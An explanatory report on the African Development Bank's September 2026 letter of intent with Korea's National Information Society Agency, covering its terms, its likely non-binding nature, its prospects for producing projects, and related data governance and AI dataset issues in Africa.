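# The September 2026 letter of intent on AI between the African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency

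## Who signed the letter of intent, and what it covers

In September 2026, the African Development Bank (the Bank) and Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) signed a letter of intent in Seoul. The Bank lends and gives grants to African countries, and NIA is a government body for digital policy. They agreed to explore cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and digital transformation in Africa for an initial term of three years. A letter of intent is a signed statement that two parties mean to work together, and it usually carries no legal duties or funding. Ousmane Fall, the Bank's Director of Industry and Trade Development, signed for the Bank, and Yoon-Seok Ko, NIA's Vice-President, signed for NIA. They signed it at the 8th ministerial conference of Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (KOAFEC), a partnership that dates from 2006.

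Almost everything public about the letter comes from one press release by the Bank, which the news site allAfrica republished on 16 September as *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership* (2026). As of early December 2026, searches in Korean and English turn up neither the text of the letter nor an announcement by NIA, though the agency may have posted a notice on its own website. The fields of work and the division of tasks are therefore known only from the Bank's summary, with no Korean version found to check it against. Individual words in that summary may also be imprecise, since the Bank gave Fall's job title in two slightly different forms in releases about the same conference.

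### The date of the signing

The Bank gave the day of the signing only as "Wednesday", but said it took place on the sidelines of the KOAFEC ministerial conference. The conference ran from 8 to 11 September, so that Wednesday was the 9th. A reader of the republished release could easily mistake the date for 16 September, which was also a Wednesday.

Other documents from the same week fit this reading. allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026 - Korea and Africa Place Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bank release that the site dated Tuesday 15 September, also states that the conference "opened on Wednesday". The French summary, allAfrica's *La KOAFEC 2026 place l'intelligence artificielle au coeur du partanariat* (2026), gives the full date as Wednesday 9 September. So the site was publishing the Bank's releases about a week late without adjusting the weekdays.

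Fall also signed a similar three-year letter in Seoul on the 9th with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a research university, the Bank reported in *KOAFEC 2026 - African Development Bank, Kaist Sign Agreement* (allAfrica, 2026). The same day, the Bank's president signed a memorandum with the head of the Export-Import Bank of Korea (Korea Eximbank), a state bank that finances exports and manages Korea's concessional loans, according to *KEXIM, African Development Bank Sign Agreement to Expand Cooperation* (Park, 2026).

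The Bank dated the signing to "Wednesday", but *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA* (Whitehead, 2026) places it "at KOAFEC Close". The conference ended on Friday 11 September, according to PressAfrik's *Le sommet Corée du Sud-Afrique aboutit sur des accords*. The confusion may come from the end of the Bank's release, where the Bank wrote that the conference "concluded with a final declaration and an action plan". Delegates adopted both documents on Wednesday 9 September, after the official opening, as the Bank stated in allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026 - Korea and Africa Adopt Ambitious Roadmap* (2026). The two accounts therefore agree if "close" means the end of the ministers' formal business. If it means the final day, they conflict, and the Bank's date is more reliable because the Bank was a party to the letter.

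No available document sets the full date beside the NIA letter, so 9 September remains an inference, though a strong one.

### The Bank and NIA

The African Development Bank dates from 1964 and has its headquarters in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. It is the largest of three legal entities in a group that also includes the African Development Fund, which lends on easy terms to low-income countries, and the much smaller Nigeria Trust Fund. The group has 54 African states as regional members and had offices in 44 of them in June 2024, according to its own description in allAfrica's *Digital Future for Africa*. Countries outside Africa can also join. Korea joined the African Development Fund in 1980 and the Bank in 1982, more than forty years before NIA signed the letter.

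NIA dates from 1987. Ko described its work in an interview for the World Bank's *Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) is a trusted partner* (2025). By that account the agency began by supporting the spread of computers and networks in Korea ("informatization", in the Korean policy vocabulary) and moved on to data and AI. It now has four priorities:

- using AI on social problems such as public safety and disaster response
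- making public services more efficient and easier for citizens to use
- narrowing the gap between people who have access to digital technology and people who do not
- working with partners at home and abroad

NIA has a fairly long record in the fourth of these. Since 2002 it has set up Information Access Centres, where people in partner countries can get online and learn digital skills, and by May 2025 it had 61 of them in 46 countries. In its release on the letter, the Bank credited NIA with sharing knowledge with about 137 countries, but did not explain what counts as sharing knowledge. That figure presumably includes lighter contacts, such as seminars and study visits, and the 46 countries with a centre are a firmer measure of where NIA has built something.

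Ko has worked at NIA since 2003, specialising in data and digital government, and ran its data department and a project on open data for AI, according to the World Government Summit's *Yoon-Seok Ko*. By May 2025 he was Vice President of Global ICT (information and communication technology) Cooperation.

The letter was signed at working level on both sides, by a director and a vice-president for international cooperation. The Bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, signed agreements that day with Korea's finance minister and the president of Korea Eximbank. NIA's head, Hwang Jong-sung, had signed the agency's memorandum with the Korea International Cooperation Agency (KOICA), the government's aid agency, earlier in 2026, as Lee reported in *NIA KOICA sign MOU to strengthen global AX cooperation*. The signatories' rank is weak evidence of how much either institution cares about the letter, since they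 are roughly the people one would expect to run such projects. It does suggest that both institutions saw the letter as a technical arrangement within a larger political event.

### KOAFEC and its 2026 conference

The name KOAFEC can refer to a partnership, a recurring ministerial conference or a trust fund, and the Bank uses it for all three in a single release.

The KOAFEC partnership began in 2006. Its founders were the Bank, Korea's Ministry of Finance and Economy and Korea Eximbank, according to the Bank in allAfrica's *Korea and Africa Chart New Course On Ai and Digital Infrastructure* (2026). NIA was not a founder, so the letter links KOAFEC to a specialist digital agency, whereas the founding Korean members deal mainly in finance.

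The ministerial conference also began in 2006, as a policy dialogue that was supposed to meet every two years, but it has met less often. Korea and the Bank held seven conferences between 2006 and 2023, according to the African Development Bank's press invitation, *8th Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (Koafec) Ministerial Conference* (2026). The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the series after the 2018 meeting until 2023, and the eighth conference came three years later.

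Korea is the only donor to the KOAFEC Trust Fund, which the Bank manages and uses largely for technical assistance and project preparation. The Bank's release on the NIA letter gives the fund's launch year as 2006, while its press invitation and its release on the KAIST letter give 2007. The most likely explanation is that someone at the Bank confused the start of the partnership with the start of the fund.

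The 2026 conference took place at the Grand Walkerhill hotel in Seoul under the theme "Harnessing AI and Digital Infrastructure for Africa's Transformation". About 800 people took part, including representatives of 45 African countries, five-sixths of the Bank's African membership. The previous conference, in Busan in 2023, drew 18 ministers and 20 vice-ministers or officials of similar rank from 38 countries, according to Asia Economy's *Restart of Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation... Ministerial Meeting Held After 5 Years*.

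Most of the formal business took place on Wednesday 9 September. Korea's prime minister, Han Seong-sook, opened the proceedings. African and Korean ministers then held two round tables on national AI policies, priorities and funding needs. The delegates adopted their declaration and action plan, and the day ended with a press conference by Ould Tah and the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol. So officials from most of the countries that might one day host a joint project were in the same city when the Bank and NIA signed.

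### The fields of work

The Bank listed five fields in its summary of the letter, and it used different verbs for them. Three are areas "earmarked for potential cooperation":

- Data governance: the rules and institutions that settle who may collect, share and use data, and for what.
- AI-ready datasets: data that is clean, labelled, documented and under a clear licence, so that developers can train or test AI systems on it.
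- Digital public infrastructure: shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build many services.

The fourth field is training and technical assistance for public-sector managers and engineers, which the two institutions "will also explore". The Bank said this was meant to improve public services through AI, support innovation and increase entrepreneurship. The last field, the roll-out of digital infrastructure, is the most tentative, as the Bank wrote only that opportunities "may also be explored".

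If the release's wording reflects the letter, data and shared systems are central, training is also a firm part of the plan, and construction is an option the parties left open. Those priorities would suit NIA, which has more experience in policy, data and public services than in financing construction. The list may be incomplete, because the Bank introduced its first three items with the word "include". The release does not tie any of the five items to a particular African country, project or sum of money.

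Much of this agenda predates the letter. In June 2021, at the Bank's request, the Bank and NIA held a two-day online seminar with about 50 participants, including ICT officials from the Bank's member countries and people from private companies. The reporter Eunmo Koo described the seminar in *NIA, "Cooperating on Africa's Digital Transformation"*. NIA presented Korea's policies on public data and its Digital New Deal, a government investment programme under which the agency had built 150 types of training data for AI. Participants debated whether any of that data would be useful in Africa. The Bank proposed joint research with NIA later that year on building cloud data centres in Africa.

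When Fall and Ko signed the letter in 2026, the two institutions agreed to explore several subjects they had already discussed at the 2021 seminar, including public data, AI datasets and digital infrastructure. This overlap makes the letter somewhat less novel, and it helps explain why the Bank says the letter lays the groundwork for an "expanded" partnership. The letter adds a fixed term, a named signatory on each side and a wider list of subjects that includes digital public infrastructure.

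### Who does what

According to the Bank, NIA contributes technical expertise from its experience making digital policy in Korea and advising other governments. The Bank describes its own role as helping to identify what African countries want and mobilising money, including from the KOAFEC Trust Fund.

NIA made a similar agreement with KOICA in a memorandum of February 2026, offering its knowledge of AI and digital policy in exchange for the use of KOICA's overseas network and aid delivery system. NIA has expertise but no lending arm and few staff in Africa, so it needs a partner of this kind. The Bank is an obvious candidate because it has offices in most African countries. In return, the Bank gains access to people who have run national data programmes.

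African governments are not parties to the letter. They would communicate their priorities to NIA mainly through the Bank, which already discusses priorities with its member countries when it plans its lending. The Bank wrote that it would "help identify" those priorities, which leaves room for governments to set their own, but the summary contains no procedure for choosing among 54 countries or for a government to apply. Korea is the only contributor to the trust fund, so if the Bank draws on it for a project, Korean money would support work that relies on Korean expertise.

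The Bank's 2026 summary does not mention Korean companies, although they were clearly part of the 2021 plans. The Bank then intended to fund digital projects in which Korean firms would take part and give technical support, and the cloud providers Naver Cloud and NHN presented their work to officials from its member countries. Moon Yong-sik, then NIA's president, said the agency aimed to help Korean ICT companies enter the African market. NIA may well still have that aim. If so, the choice of systems and suppliers in any joint project will matter to African governments, because they could be taking advice on digital policy from an agency that also wants to open their markets to Korean firms.

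## What the letter commits the two institutions to

The letter almost certainly creates no legal duty for the Bank or NIA. According to the Bank's summary, they agreed to spend three years looking for projects they could carry out together, and each described what it would contribute. Any project would still need a further agreement, funding and an African government that wants it.

### Letters, memoranda and financing agreements

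The best guide to the letter's likely contents is a similar statement of intent on climate, pollution and nature conservation, which the Bank and Japan's environment ministry drew up in 2025 and whose full text is public. The *Statement of Intent* gives neither side rights or binding obligations under domestic or international law. Each side keeps control of its own decisions and pays its own costs, and neither can sign contracts for the other. Before they start any joint activity, they should make a separate arrangement for it.

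The aims of the Japanese statement are just as modest. Its expected outcome is "the conclusion of the discussions" on three subjects. The planned activities are regular meetings and, "if appropriate", a concept note that might propose a fund. The Bank and the ministry could therefore do everything in the statement without starting a project. The NIA letter differs in at least one respect, since it has a three-year term and the Japanese statement has no end date. Still, the Bank probably did not accept heavier duties towards a Korean agency than towards a Japanese ministry.

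The title "letter of intent" does not by itself determine whether the letter is legally binding. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that helps develop international law, is working out how to tell binding agreements from non-binding ones. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026), chair of the drafting committee, presented the first five draft conclusions. These are provisional and cover agreements made by government agencies and international organisations as well as states.

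Under the committee's test, whether a document is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that it is not binding is "normally sufficient", but other provisions, such as one on settling disputes, can contradict it. If a document doesn't state whether it is binding, lawyers weigh its wording, the circumstances and the participants' later conduct. Fife cited a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya that the International Court of Justice held to be a binding treaty despite its title.

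The NIA letter appears to be non-binding, based on the available evidence: its title, its exploratory wording and the absence of any sum of money. The Bank also called it an "agreement", but that word has no fixed legal meaning, and the committee uses it for non-binding documents too.

A memorandum of understanding is not necessarily more binding than a letter of intent. The Bank sometimes treats the letter as the earlier step. Channel Africa reported that the Bank had signed one with the Central American development bank CABEI and expected a memorandum to follow. A memorandum can also be more closely tied to funding. USTDA, the United States agency that funds early work on infrastructure projects abroad, renewed its memorandum with the Bank for five years, partly to find projects that could use USTDA's preparation grants. But IDEV's *Lessons on the Effectiveness of Development Partnerships*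 (2019), a review of 38 studies by the Bank's independent evaluation unit, found that some memoranda had no clear framework or timeline.

Partnership documents differ more clearly by whether they commit money than by their titles. According to IDEV, the Bank and most similar institutions require legal agreements for partnerships that involve financial commitments, and treat other partnerships separately. The Bank has signed both kinds at KOAFEC ministerial conferences. In Busan in 2023, it signed two funding agreements with Korea's government, the first worth $28.6 million (Nairametrics, 2023).

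The usual differences are as follows:

| | Letter of intent | Memorandum of understanding | Grant agreement | Loan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A director, vice-president or president | Often a vice-president or the head of the institution | The funder and the recipient | The Bank and the borrower, often a government, after the Bank's board approves |
| Does it bind? | Usually not | Usually not, but the text decides | Yes | Yes |
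| Does it carry money? | Usually not | Usually not, though it may point to a source | Yes, without repayment | Yes, with repayment |

### The wording of the release

In a release that allAfrica republished, the Bank described the letter as a framework "for exploring joint initiatives". The wording on the five fields of work is similarly tentative and does not oblige either institution to produce a dataset, run a course or build a data centre.

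The firmest wording is in the division of tasks, where the Bank used "will" for both sides but did not specify how much expertise NIA would provide or how much help the Bank itself would give. NIA could meet its commitment by holding one seminar or by posting a team of engineers abroad for a year. The Bank's promise to "mobilise financing" could mean a Bank loan, a grant from the KOAFEC Trust Fund or a request to another donor.

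The Bank named no budget, country, project or target, and mentioned no joint committee, duty to report or deadline before the end of the term. The letter itself may contain some practical details of this kind, as the Japanese statement does by naming two contact people at the Bank and a contact office at the ministry. If the three years run from the signing, they end in September 2029, and the word "initial" suggests the parties could then renew.

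Readers could easily mistake some sentences in the release for commitments under the letter. The large sums and the numbers of start-ups and jobs relate to the trust fund's past work. The Bank also wrote that "concrete AI-related projects will be implemented in several African countries", in agriculture, water, health, governance and training. This refers to the action plan that delegates adopted at the ministerial conference, which covers 2027 and 2028, according to allAfrica's *Korea and Africa Adopt Ambitious Roadmap to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). NIA may work on some of those projects, but the release does not assign it any.

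### Who signs the Bank's letters

A director signed the NIA letter for the Bank, which is towards the lower end of the range of seniority for signatories of such letters. On the same day in Seoul, the Bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, signed the letter to set up the Korea-Africa AI Hub, a planned platform for AI projects in Africa (allAfrica, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub*, 2026). In May 2026 he had signed a letter with the head of BDEAC, the development bank of the Central African states (African Development Bank, 2026). His predecessor, Akinwumi Adesina, signed a letter on financial crime with the head of INTERPOL, the international police organisation (INTERPOL, 2025).

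Protocol partly explains this pattern. NIA sent a vice-president, so a signature by Ould Tah would have looked mismatched in rank. But the Bank's president does not always sign when the other institution sends its head. CABEI's executive president signed opposite a Bank vice-president, and the managing director of the African Solidarity Fund signed opposite a Bank director in June 2024 (African Development Bank, 2024).

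Subject matter is probably a factor too. The BDEAC letter prepares the Bank to help strengthen another bank's finances, and the INTERPOL letter involves the Bank's own anti-corruption office. Both subjects are closer to the president's direct responsibilities than data governance is.

A signatory's rank has little bearing on whether a letter is binding, but it could affect what happens next. A director can assign staff in his own department. To turn an idea into a loan, he presumably also has to persuade country offices and senior managers, who have other projects to consider.

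### From letter to project

The African Development Bank's *Project cycle* divides the life of a project into six stages. Coralde and Tamonan, in *Explore AfDB's funding pipeline*, an article for the development news service Devex, count nine. Suppose an African government wanted a loan to build a national data exchange with NIA's advice. The path would run roughly like this:

1. The government and the Bank agree on priorities in a country strategy paper, which guides the Bank's work in that country. The data exchange has to fit them.
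2. The government, the Bank and NIA write a concept that describes the problem, the proposed system and a rough cost. If the letter follows the Japanese model, the Bank and NIA also make a specific arrangement for their joint work.
3. The government examines the technical, economic, social and environmental sides of the project, with the Bank's support. A preparation grant could pay for the studies.
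4. A Bank team carries out an appraisal, in which it consults the people and organisations involved and judges whether the project is feasible.
5. The parties negotiate terms, and the Bank's board of directors decides whether to approve the loan.
6. The government authorises the loan, which takes effect once the agreed conditions are met.
7. An executing agency, often a ministry, buys the equipment and services and runs the project under the Bank's supervision.
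8. The Bank writes a completion report 12 to 24 months after the work ends.

On this timetable, the work would have to end by September 2028, two years after the signing, for a completion report to appear within the letter's three-year term. That is very unlikely for a loan project that nobody had publicly named when Fall and Ko signed the letter. Any results by September 2029, when the term ends, are more likely to be seminars, studies or advice to ministries, which do not need a loan. As far as is known, the Bank and NIA had no letter when they held a two-day seminar in 2021.

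A proposal could stall at the start, because neither signatory can make a government ask for an AI project. A finance ministry close to its borrowing limit may prefer to borrow for roads or electricity. Coralde and Tamonan warn that the Bank can later drop a project from its pipeline without notice. Projects can still run into trouble after approval. IDEV found that partnerships often suffered from slow design and approval, too few staff, and mismatches between partners' procurement and financial reporting rules.

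Outsiders can follow some of this in public records. The most useful is probably the Bank's quarterly operational summary, which lists projects under consideration and recently approved. The June 2021 issue contained 163 projects in 48 countries, worth $18 billion, so any project that results from the NIA letter would be one entry among many. Although the summary is meant to be quarterly, the Bank published it only once a year in 2018 and 2019, and three times in 2020. A listing also doesn't guarantee a project, since the African Development Bank (2016) cautioned in one issue that titles, descriptions and loan amounts were all tentative.

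Firmer evidence comes later in the project cycle. Once the board approves a loan, the Bank posts the resolution and related documents online. Tender notices would show that an agency had started buying, and the completion report would later give the Bank's own account of the results.

Small activities are harder to trace. A training course might appear only in an NIA news item or in a progress report on the KOAFEC action plan, if the partners publish one. IDEV found that most global partnerships and their activities were missing from accessible databases, so a search of loan records alone could miss work done under the letter.

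### What came of earlier letters

The Bank has signed many documents of this kind, and four of them make useful comparisons. The public announcements establish who signed and what they planned. They do not document any results, but they were written around the time of signing, so this does not mean that nothing followed.

The closest precedent is the Bank's 2023 joint technical assistance agreement with the Korea Environmental Industry and Technology Institute (KEITI), another specialised Korean body. They signed it on 14 September 2023 at the previous KOAFEC ministerial conference (Ranjan, 2023, *African Development Bank and KEITTI Partner to Boost Climate-Resilient Technologies in Africa*). A vice-president, at least one level above Fall, signed for the Bank. KEITI was to help prepare projects in water, energy, climate and the reuse of materials, a more specific task than NIA's. When Fall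 and Ko signed the NIA letter, the KEITI agreement had been running for almost exactly three years, the same length as the letter's term. If the partners can name projects that KEITI helped prepare, or the Bank's records list any, those projects would be the best available evidence of what NIA might achieve.

Statistics Korea, the national statistics office, signed a memorandum with the Bank at the same conference. The memorandum's subjects overlap with NIA's interest in public data. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Statistics Korea and African Development Bank Sign MOU*, the partners agreed to work on evidence for policy through the Africa Information Highway, the Bank's data-sharing platform; on the use of administrative records for statistics; and on national statistical strategies. Progress would be fairly easy to recognise, for example if a national strategy credited Korean advice,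 but the announcement gave no country or date for such a strategy.

Google's letter of intent with the Bank had a much more prominent launch. They signed it in New York during the 78th United Nations General Assembly in September 2023, according to Development Diaries' *AfDB, Google Strike Digital Partnership Deal*. Google offered to help entrepreneurs and small firms go digital, find finance and learn online marketing. The $1.9 billion cited in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank and Google collaborate on digital transformation in Africa* is money the Bank had already invested in digital projects over the decade before the letter. The announcement did not say how many firms Google would help, so its work cannot be measured against a stated target.

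The oldest of the four is a 2018 letter with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a network of centres for advanced study. A Bank vice-president and the institute's president signed it during the Bank's annual meetings in Busan. In its announcement, the Bank called a joint programme to train mathematicians and scientists a "possible outcome". Eight years is long enough for such a programme to have started, but the announcement alone does not show whether it did.

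Some of the Bank's other partnerships have lasted. In June 2025, its president and the president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank signed a memorandum that built on one from 2018, according to AIIB (2025). Renewal is modest evidence of value, since both sides chose to continue, but it takes little effort and does not show that the partnership produced a project.

The record is much clearer for partnerships that include funding. Japan and the Bank set up a joint programme for private-sector development in 2005. By 2016, one part of it had co-financed 21 projects, with more than $1.4 billion from Japan's aid agency and $3.3 billion from the Bank, according to IDEV's review. Because that programme began with a lender on each side, it shows what committed funding can do but is little guide to what funding NIA's expertise will attract.

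### Whether such letters are worth signing

The main reason to sign the letter is that it requires so little. A director can sign it, and no African government takes on debt. The letter gives NIA's staff an official reason to approach the Bank's country offices, and it gives the Bank's staff a contact when a ministry asks about data policy. If an idea turns out badly, either side can drop it without breaking a contract. A binding agreement would take longer to negotiate, and it would be odd to start before any country had asked for a project.

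There is also some evidence that formality helps. IDEV cited a comparison at the Asian Development Bank in which evaluators judged 82 percent of formal partnerships effective, against 63 percent of informal ones. The gap may overstate the benefit of formal agreements, because institutions are more likely to formalise partnerships that already look promising. The figures also come from a different bank, and a letter this loose may be closer to an informal partnership.

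The case against a letter of intent is that signing it can become the main achievement. Both institutions get publicity on the first day, while finding a country, a budget and staff comes later and attracts less attention. Knowledge partnerships seem especially prone to this. IDEV found that the institutions it reviewed gave them lower priority than lending, and that lack of resources was the main obstacle. At the Asian Development Bank, most of the "knowledge hubs" failed because of vague design, too little money and weak links to the bank's technical staff. Collaboration there worked better when partners prepared specific projects together.

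IDEV has since evaluated the Bank's own partnerships, and the Bank drew on that work when it revised its trust fund policy. So the Bank has had reason to know about these problems for several years.

On balance the letter was worth signing, because the cost was small and NIA has useful experience to offer. That argument weakens with each additional letter, since each one needs staff to follow it up. Fall signed two letters on the same day, and the one with KAIST also covers AI datasets, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, Kaist Sign Agreement to Advance Africa's Digital Transformation* (2026). Unless the Bank gives staff time to pursue both, the two Korean partners could be waiting for the same few officials to find them a country to work in.

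## Data governance, AI-ready datasets and digital public infrastructure

The first three fields in the Bank's summary of the letter depend on one another. For example, a ministry that wants to record people's voices for an AI system needs rules on consent and reuse, and the finished system will be of limited use if it cannot check who is calling or look up their records. NIA has worked on all three in Korea. Its dataset work is the easiest to judge because Korea's state auditor has just examined it.

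### Data governance

Work on data governance starts with a country's existing laws and the data its institutions hold. Officials then set rules for each kind of data, including whether it may leave the country. This work produces laws and a regulator, as well as routine tools such as a standard form that one ministry uses to request records from another.

If a health ministry wants to let a company train a diagnostic model on old clinic records, someone has to decide whether patients who gave their details for treatment must consent again, how thoroughly to remove names, and whether the company may copy the files to a server abroad. Without settled rules, whether the company gets all the records or none depends on how cautious the official is.

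The main continental text is the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. Two people from the African Development Bank contributed to it, so the Bank should know it well. The framework consists of recommendations, which have little effect until governments write them into national law and practice. Its principles for handling data include consent, limits on collection, a stated purpose, security and accountability. For a project with NIA, these recommendations probably matter most:

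- Governments should have independent and well-funded data protection authorities.
- Data regulators should issue guidelines early on for sorting data into categories, since personal and non-personal data need different treatment.
- Open data standards should give African researchers and entrepreneurs access to non-personal data and to some kinds of personal data.
- People should be able to move their data from one provider to another.
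- Governments should favour "politically neutral partnerships" that respect sovereignty and national ownership.

These principles mainly concern member states but also apply to other bodies, such as public-private partnerships, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*. A joint project between the Bank, NIA and a government would almost certainly have to take them into account.

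The framework left the movement of data between countries largely to later work. The African Union Commission has since drafted common rules on data categories, data sharing and cross-border flows, and presented them to experts from member states at a workshop in Addis Ababa, as reported in PANA's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*. The categories matter because few people want to keep all data in their country or share all of it. Panellists from African organisations argued in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* (2024) for deciding by type of data what should stay in a country and what it can share.

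National law has advanced further than the continental rules. By April 2026, 44 African countries had data protection laws and 37 had a working authority to enforce them, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey of 54 countries by a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya. CIPIT counts only seven countries without a general law, which leaves three of the 54 unaccounted for. The payments company Yellow Card counts 45 laws and 39 authorities, as reported in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). By either count, at least six countries appear to have a law but no working regulator.

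Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi all passed data protection laws between June 2025 and January 2026, MyJoyOnline reported. Some regulators have also begun to punish offenders. WeeTracker reported that Nigeria's regulator fined the broadcaster MultiChoice $500,000, and that a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender in July 2025 for using personal data without consent, the country's first criminal conviction in a data protection case.

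Data protection may be weak even where a country has a privacy law and a regulator. In IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, Bridget Andere of the digital rights group Access Now said the two main obstacles to implementing the laws were the number of exemptions and the regulators' lack of independence. Better technical advice will not fix either problem if a government wants its security services exempt.

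NIA is also an odd choice for some of this work, because Korea's privacy regulator is a separate body, the Personal Information Protection Commission. NIA knows more about how ministries can organise, share and publish data. A country with a working regulator could use that knowledge immediately, while one still setting up its regulator may learn more from the commission, or from Kenya or Nigeria.

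### How to make an AI-ready dataset

The raw material of a dataset might be recordings, photographs, sensor readings or paper records. The finished product is a set of files that a developer who had no part in the project can understand, use legally and trust. Between the two there are roughly eight steps:

1. **Collection.** The team decides what the data is for and gathers examples that resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. A crop-disease model that learned from photographs taken in good light will struggle with a farmer's picture at dusk.
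2. **Consent.** People agree to specific uses of their voice, face or records, including AI training and reuse by others. In practice this has to happen before or during collection, since finding thousands of people again is rarely possible.
3. **Cleaning.** Staff remove duplicates, broken files and details that could identify someone.
4. **Labelling.** Annotators add the answer that a model should learn, such as the words in a recording or the outline of a tumour in a scan.
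5. **Quality checks.** Other people label a sample again, and software checks that every file has the right label attached.
6. **Documentation.** The team records where the data came from, who labelled it and what is missing.
7. **Licensing.** The owner sets out who may use the data, for what, and whether they may sell products based on it.
8. **Release.** Users get the files by download or on a controlled system. Somebody then has to correct mistakes and keep the data up to date.

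Errors made in early steps are expensive to fix later. *Audit Inspection Method for Data Quality of Generative AI Information System* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that auditors inspect each stage of the work as well as the finished data. At each stage, they would check the procedure, its output and its performance.

### The NIA data portal

NIA runs AI Hub, Korea's public platform for AI training data. In June 2021 the science ministry and NIA began to release 170 types of data on it. Koo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Opens 110 Additional AI Training Data Types* that these included dialect speech, video for correcting golf swings and medical images for diagnosing dementia and cancer, and that NIA held back 110 of the 170 types for about a week while it completed quality checks and corrections.

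Between 2017 and 2024 the science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.1 billion, on the programme's 908 datasets, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). That is an average of about $1.2 million per dataset. The total is more than eight times what Korea had paid into the KOAFEC Trust Fund by May 2026, so no African country should expect to copy the programme at close to full scale.

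The latest big release came in August 2026, two weeks before the KOAFEC conference. It contained 29 datasets, with about 35 million records in all, that five Korean teams had built while developing their own large AI models (Kim, 2026, *Dokpamo's 5 Teams Analyze 35.44 Million AI Data Points*). Before publication, NIA and an industry association checked the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and left out anything with a restrictive licence. The government had put 15 billion won (about $10 million) into this data in 2025, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026, *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방*).

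#### Who can use it

Companies, researchers and students in Korea can download most of the August release for free. For more sensitive data, they apply to use the "Safe Zone", a controlled environment that NIA operates. MLex (2026) reported that Korea's media regulator also chose the Safe Zone for about 1.17 million broadcast and video records, so that developers could work with them without worrying about copyright or the rights of people on screen.

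On AI Hub's application form (*인공지능 학습용 데이터 사용신청서*), applicants can identify themselves as large or small companies, universities, government bodies, research institutes or individuals, which gives some idea of the portal's intended users. They may request up to three datasets at a time and must give a reason for each.

Foreigners have a harder time using the portal. VoxKitchen's *KsponSpeech*, a guide to a widely used Korean speech dataset there, says that registration, approval and non-standard terms can be barriers for users outside Korea, although the form does accept names in English capitals. Kim describes the August data as free for domestic users and does not mention foreign ones. According to the World Bank, NIA's president, Hwang Jong-sung, has announced a programme with it to offer other countries AI training data and computing power, so partner governments may get better access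 than ordinary foreign applicants.

#### What the auditors found

On 12 August 2026, four weeks before Fall and Ko signed the letter, Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published a critical report on these programmes. The auditors found that some public datasets were difficult or impossible to use for AI training because annotations were wrong or files did not match their labels. Agencies had also duplicated each other's work. For example, the privacy commission had paid for 1,000 images of mouths whose content was similar to part of a science ministry dataset. The auditors told the ministry to coordinate projects better and set common quality standards, and told NIA to maintain datasets better after completion.

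OECD's *Audit Reveals Poor Quality and Management of South Korean Public AI Training* (2026) also lists missing data and a lack of third-party checks as problems. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weaker evidence than the audit itself.

Critics had raised some of these problems years earlier. Asia Economy's *Hong Seok-jun "Poor Operation of Data Dam"* (2021) reports that the lawmaker Hong Seok-jun complained at a parliamentary audit that many datasets had not been updated for two or three years, and that part-time workers with one or two hours of training were labelling the data. His remarks alone would be weak evidence, since he was attacking a government programme, but the auditors' findings on annotation and maintenance make them much more credible.

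This evidence suggests that the number of datasets is a poor measure of a data programme, although the published summaries give no failure rate and so do not show that most of the 908 datasets are bad. Korea's science ministry is now preparing the first full inventory of training data across ministries and public agencies, and plans to pick out 100 datasets with high potential, Digital Today reported. An African government could make such an inventory at very little cost before paying for anything new.

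### A worked case: speech data for Yoruba

Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, mostly in south-western Nigeria and neighbouring Benin. Nigeria could, for example, ask the Bank and NIA to help build a Yoruba speech dataset so that a health line could understand callers who don't speak English. The Bank and NIA have announced no such project, but it would fit the letter's second field well.

A team building a Yoruba speech dataset could borrow much, but not all, of the design of KsponSpeech, a Korean one. KsponSpeech contains about 969 hours of conversation from roughly 2,000 people, or just under half an hour each. Transcribers wrote everything down twice, once in standard spelling and once as the speaker pronounced it.

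| Step | What could come from Korea | What has to come from Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Recording methods, file standards, a sampling plan | A choice of dialects, ages and places, and people who can recruit speakers |
| Consent | A model form that covers AI training and reuse | Terms that satisfy Nigerian law, and an explanation in spoken Yoruba for people who do not read |
| Cleaning | Tools that find noise, silence and duplicates | Knowledge of which names and local details could identify a speaker |
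| Labelling | The double transcription method | Spelling rules and trained Yoruba transcribers |
| Quality checks | Software that matches files to labels, audits at each stage | Reviewers who can tell a mistake from a dialect form |
| Documentation | Templates | An honest account of which speakers are missing |
| Licence and release | Experience with downloads and the Safe Zone | Decisions on who may use the data and where it is stored |

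Labelling would be the hardest part to transfer. Yoruba is a tonal language, so pitch can distinguish words such as *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ́* (hoe) and *ọkọ̀* (vehicle). Many people leave out the tone marks in everyday writing, so even fluent speakers would need practice to transcribe consistently. An hour or two of training, as in Hong's complaint, would not be enough. Callers also switch into English mid-sentence, and the team would need a rule for that before transcription starts.

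Korea has dealt with the problem of dialects before. NIA's 2021 release included speech from the Gyeongsang, Jeolla and Jeju regions because voice assistants had trouble understanding those dialects. NIA could advise on how much dialect speech to collect, but Nigerian linguists are needed to choose the dialects.

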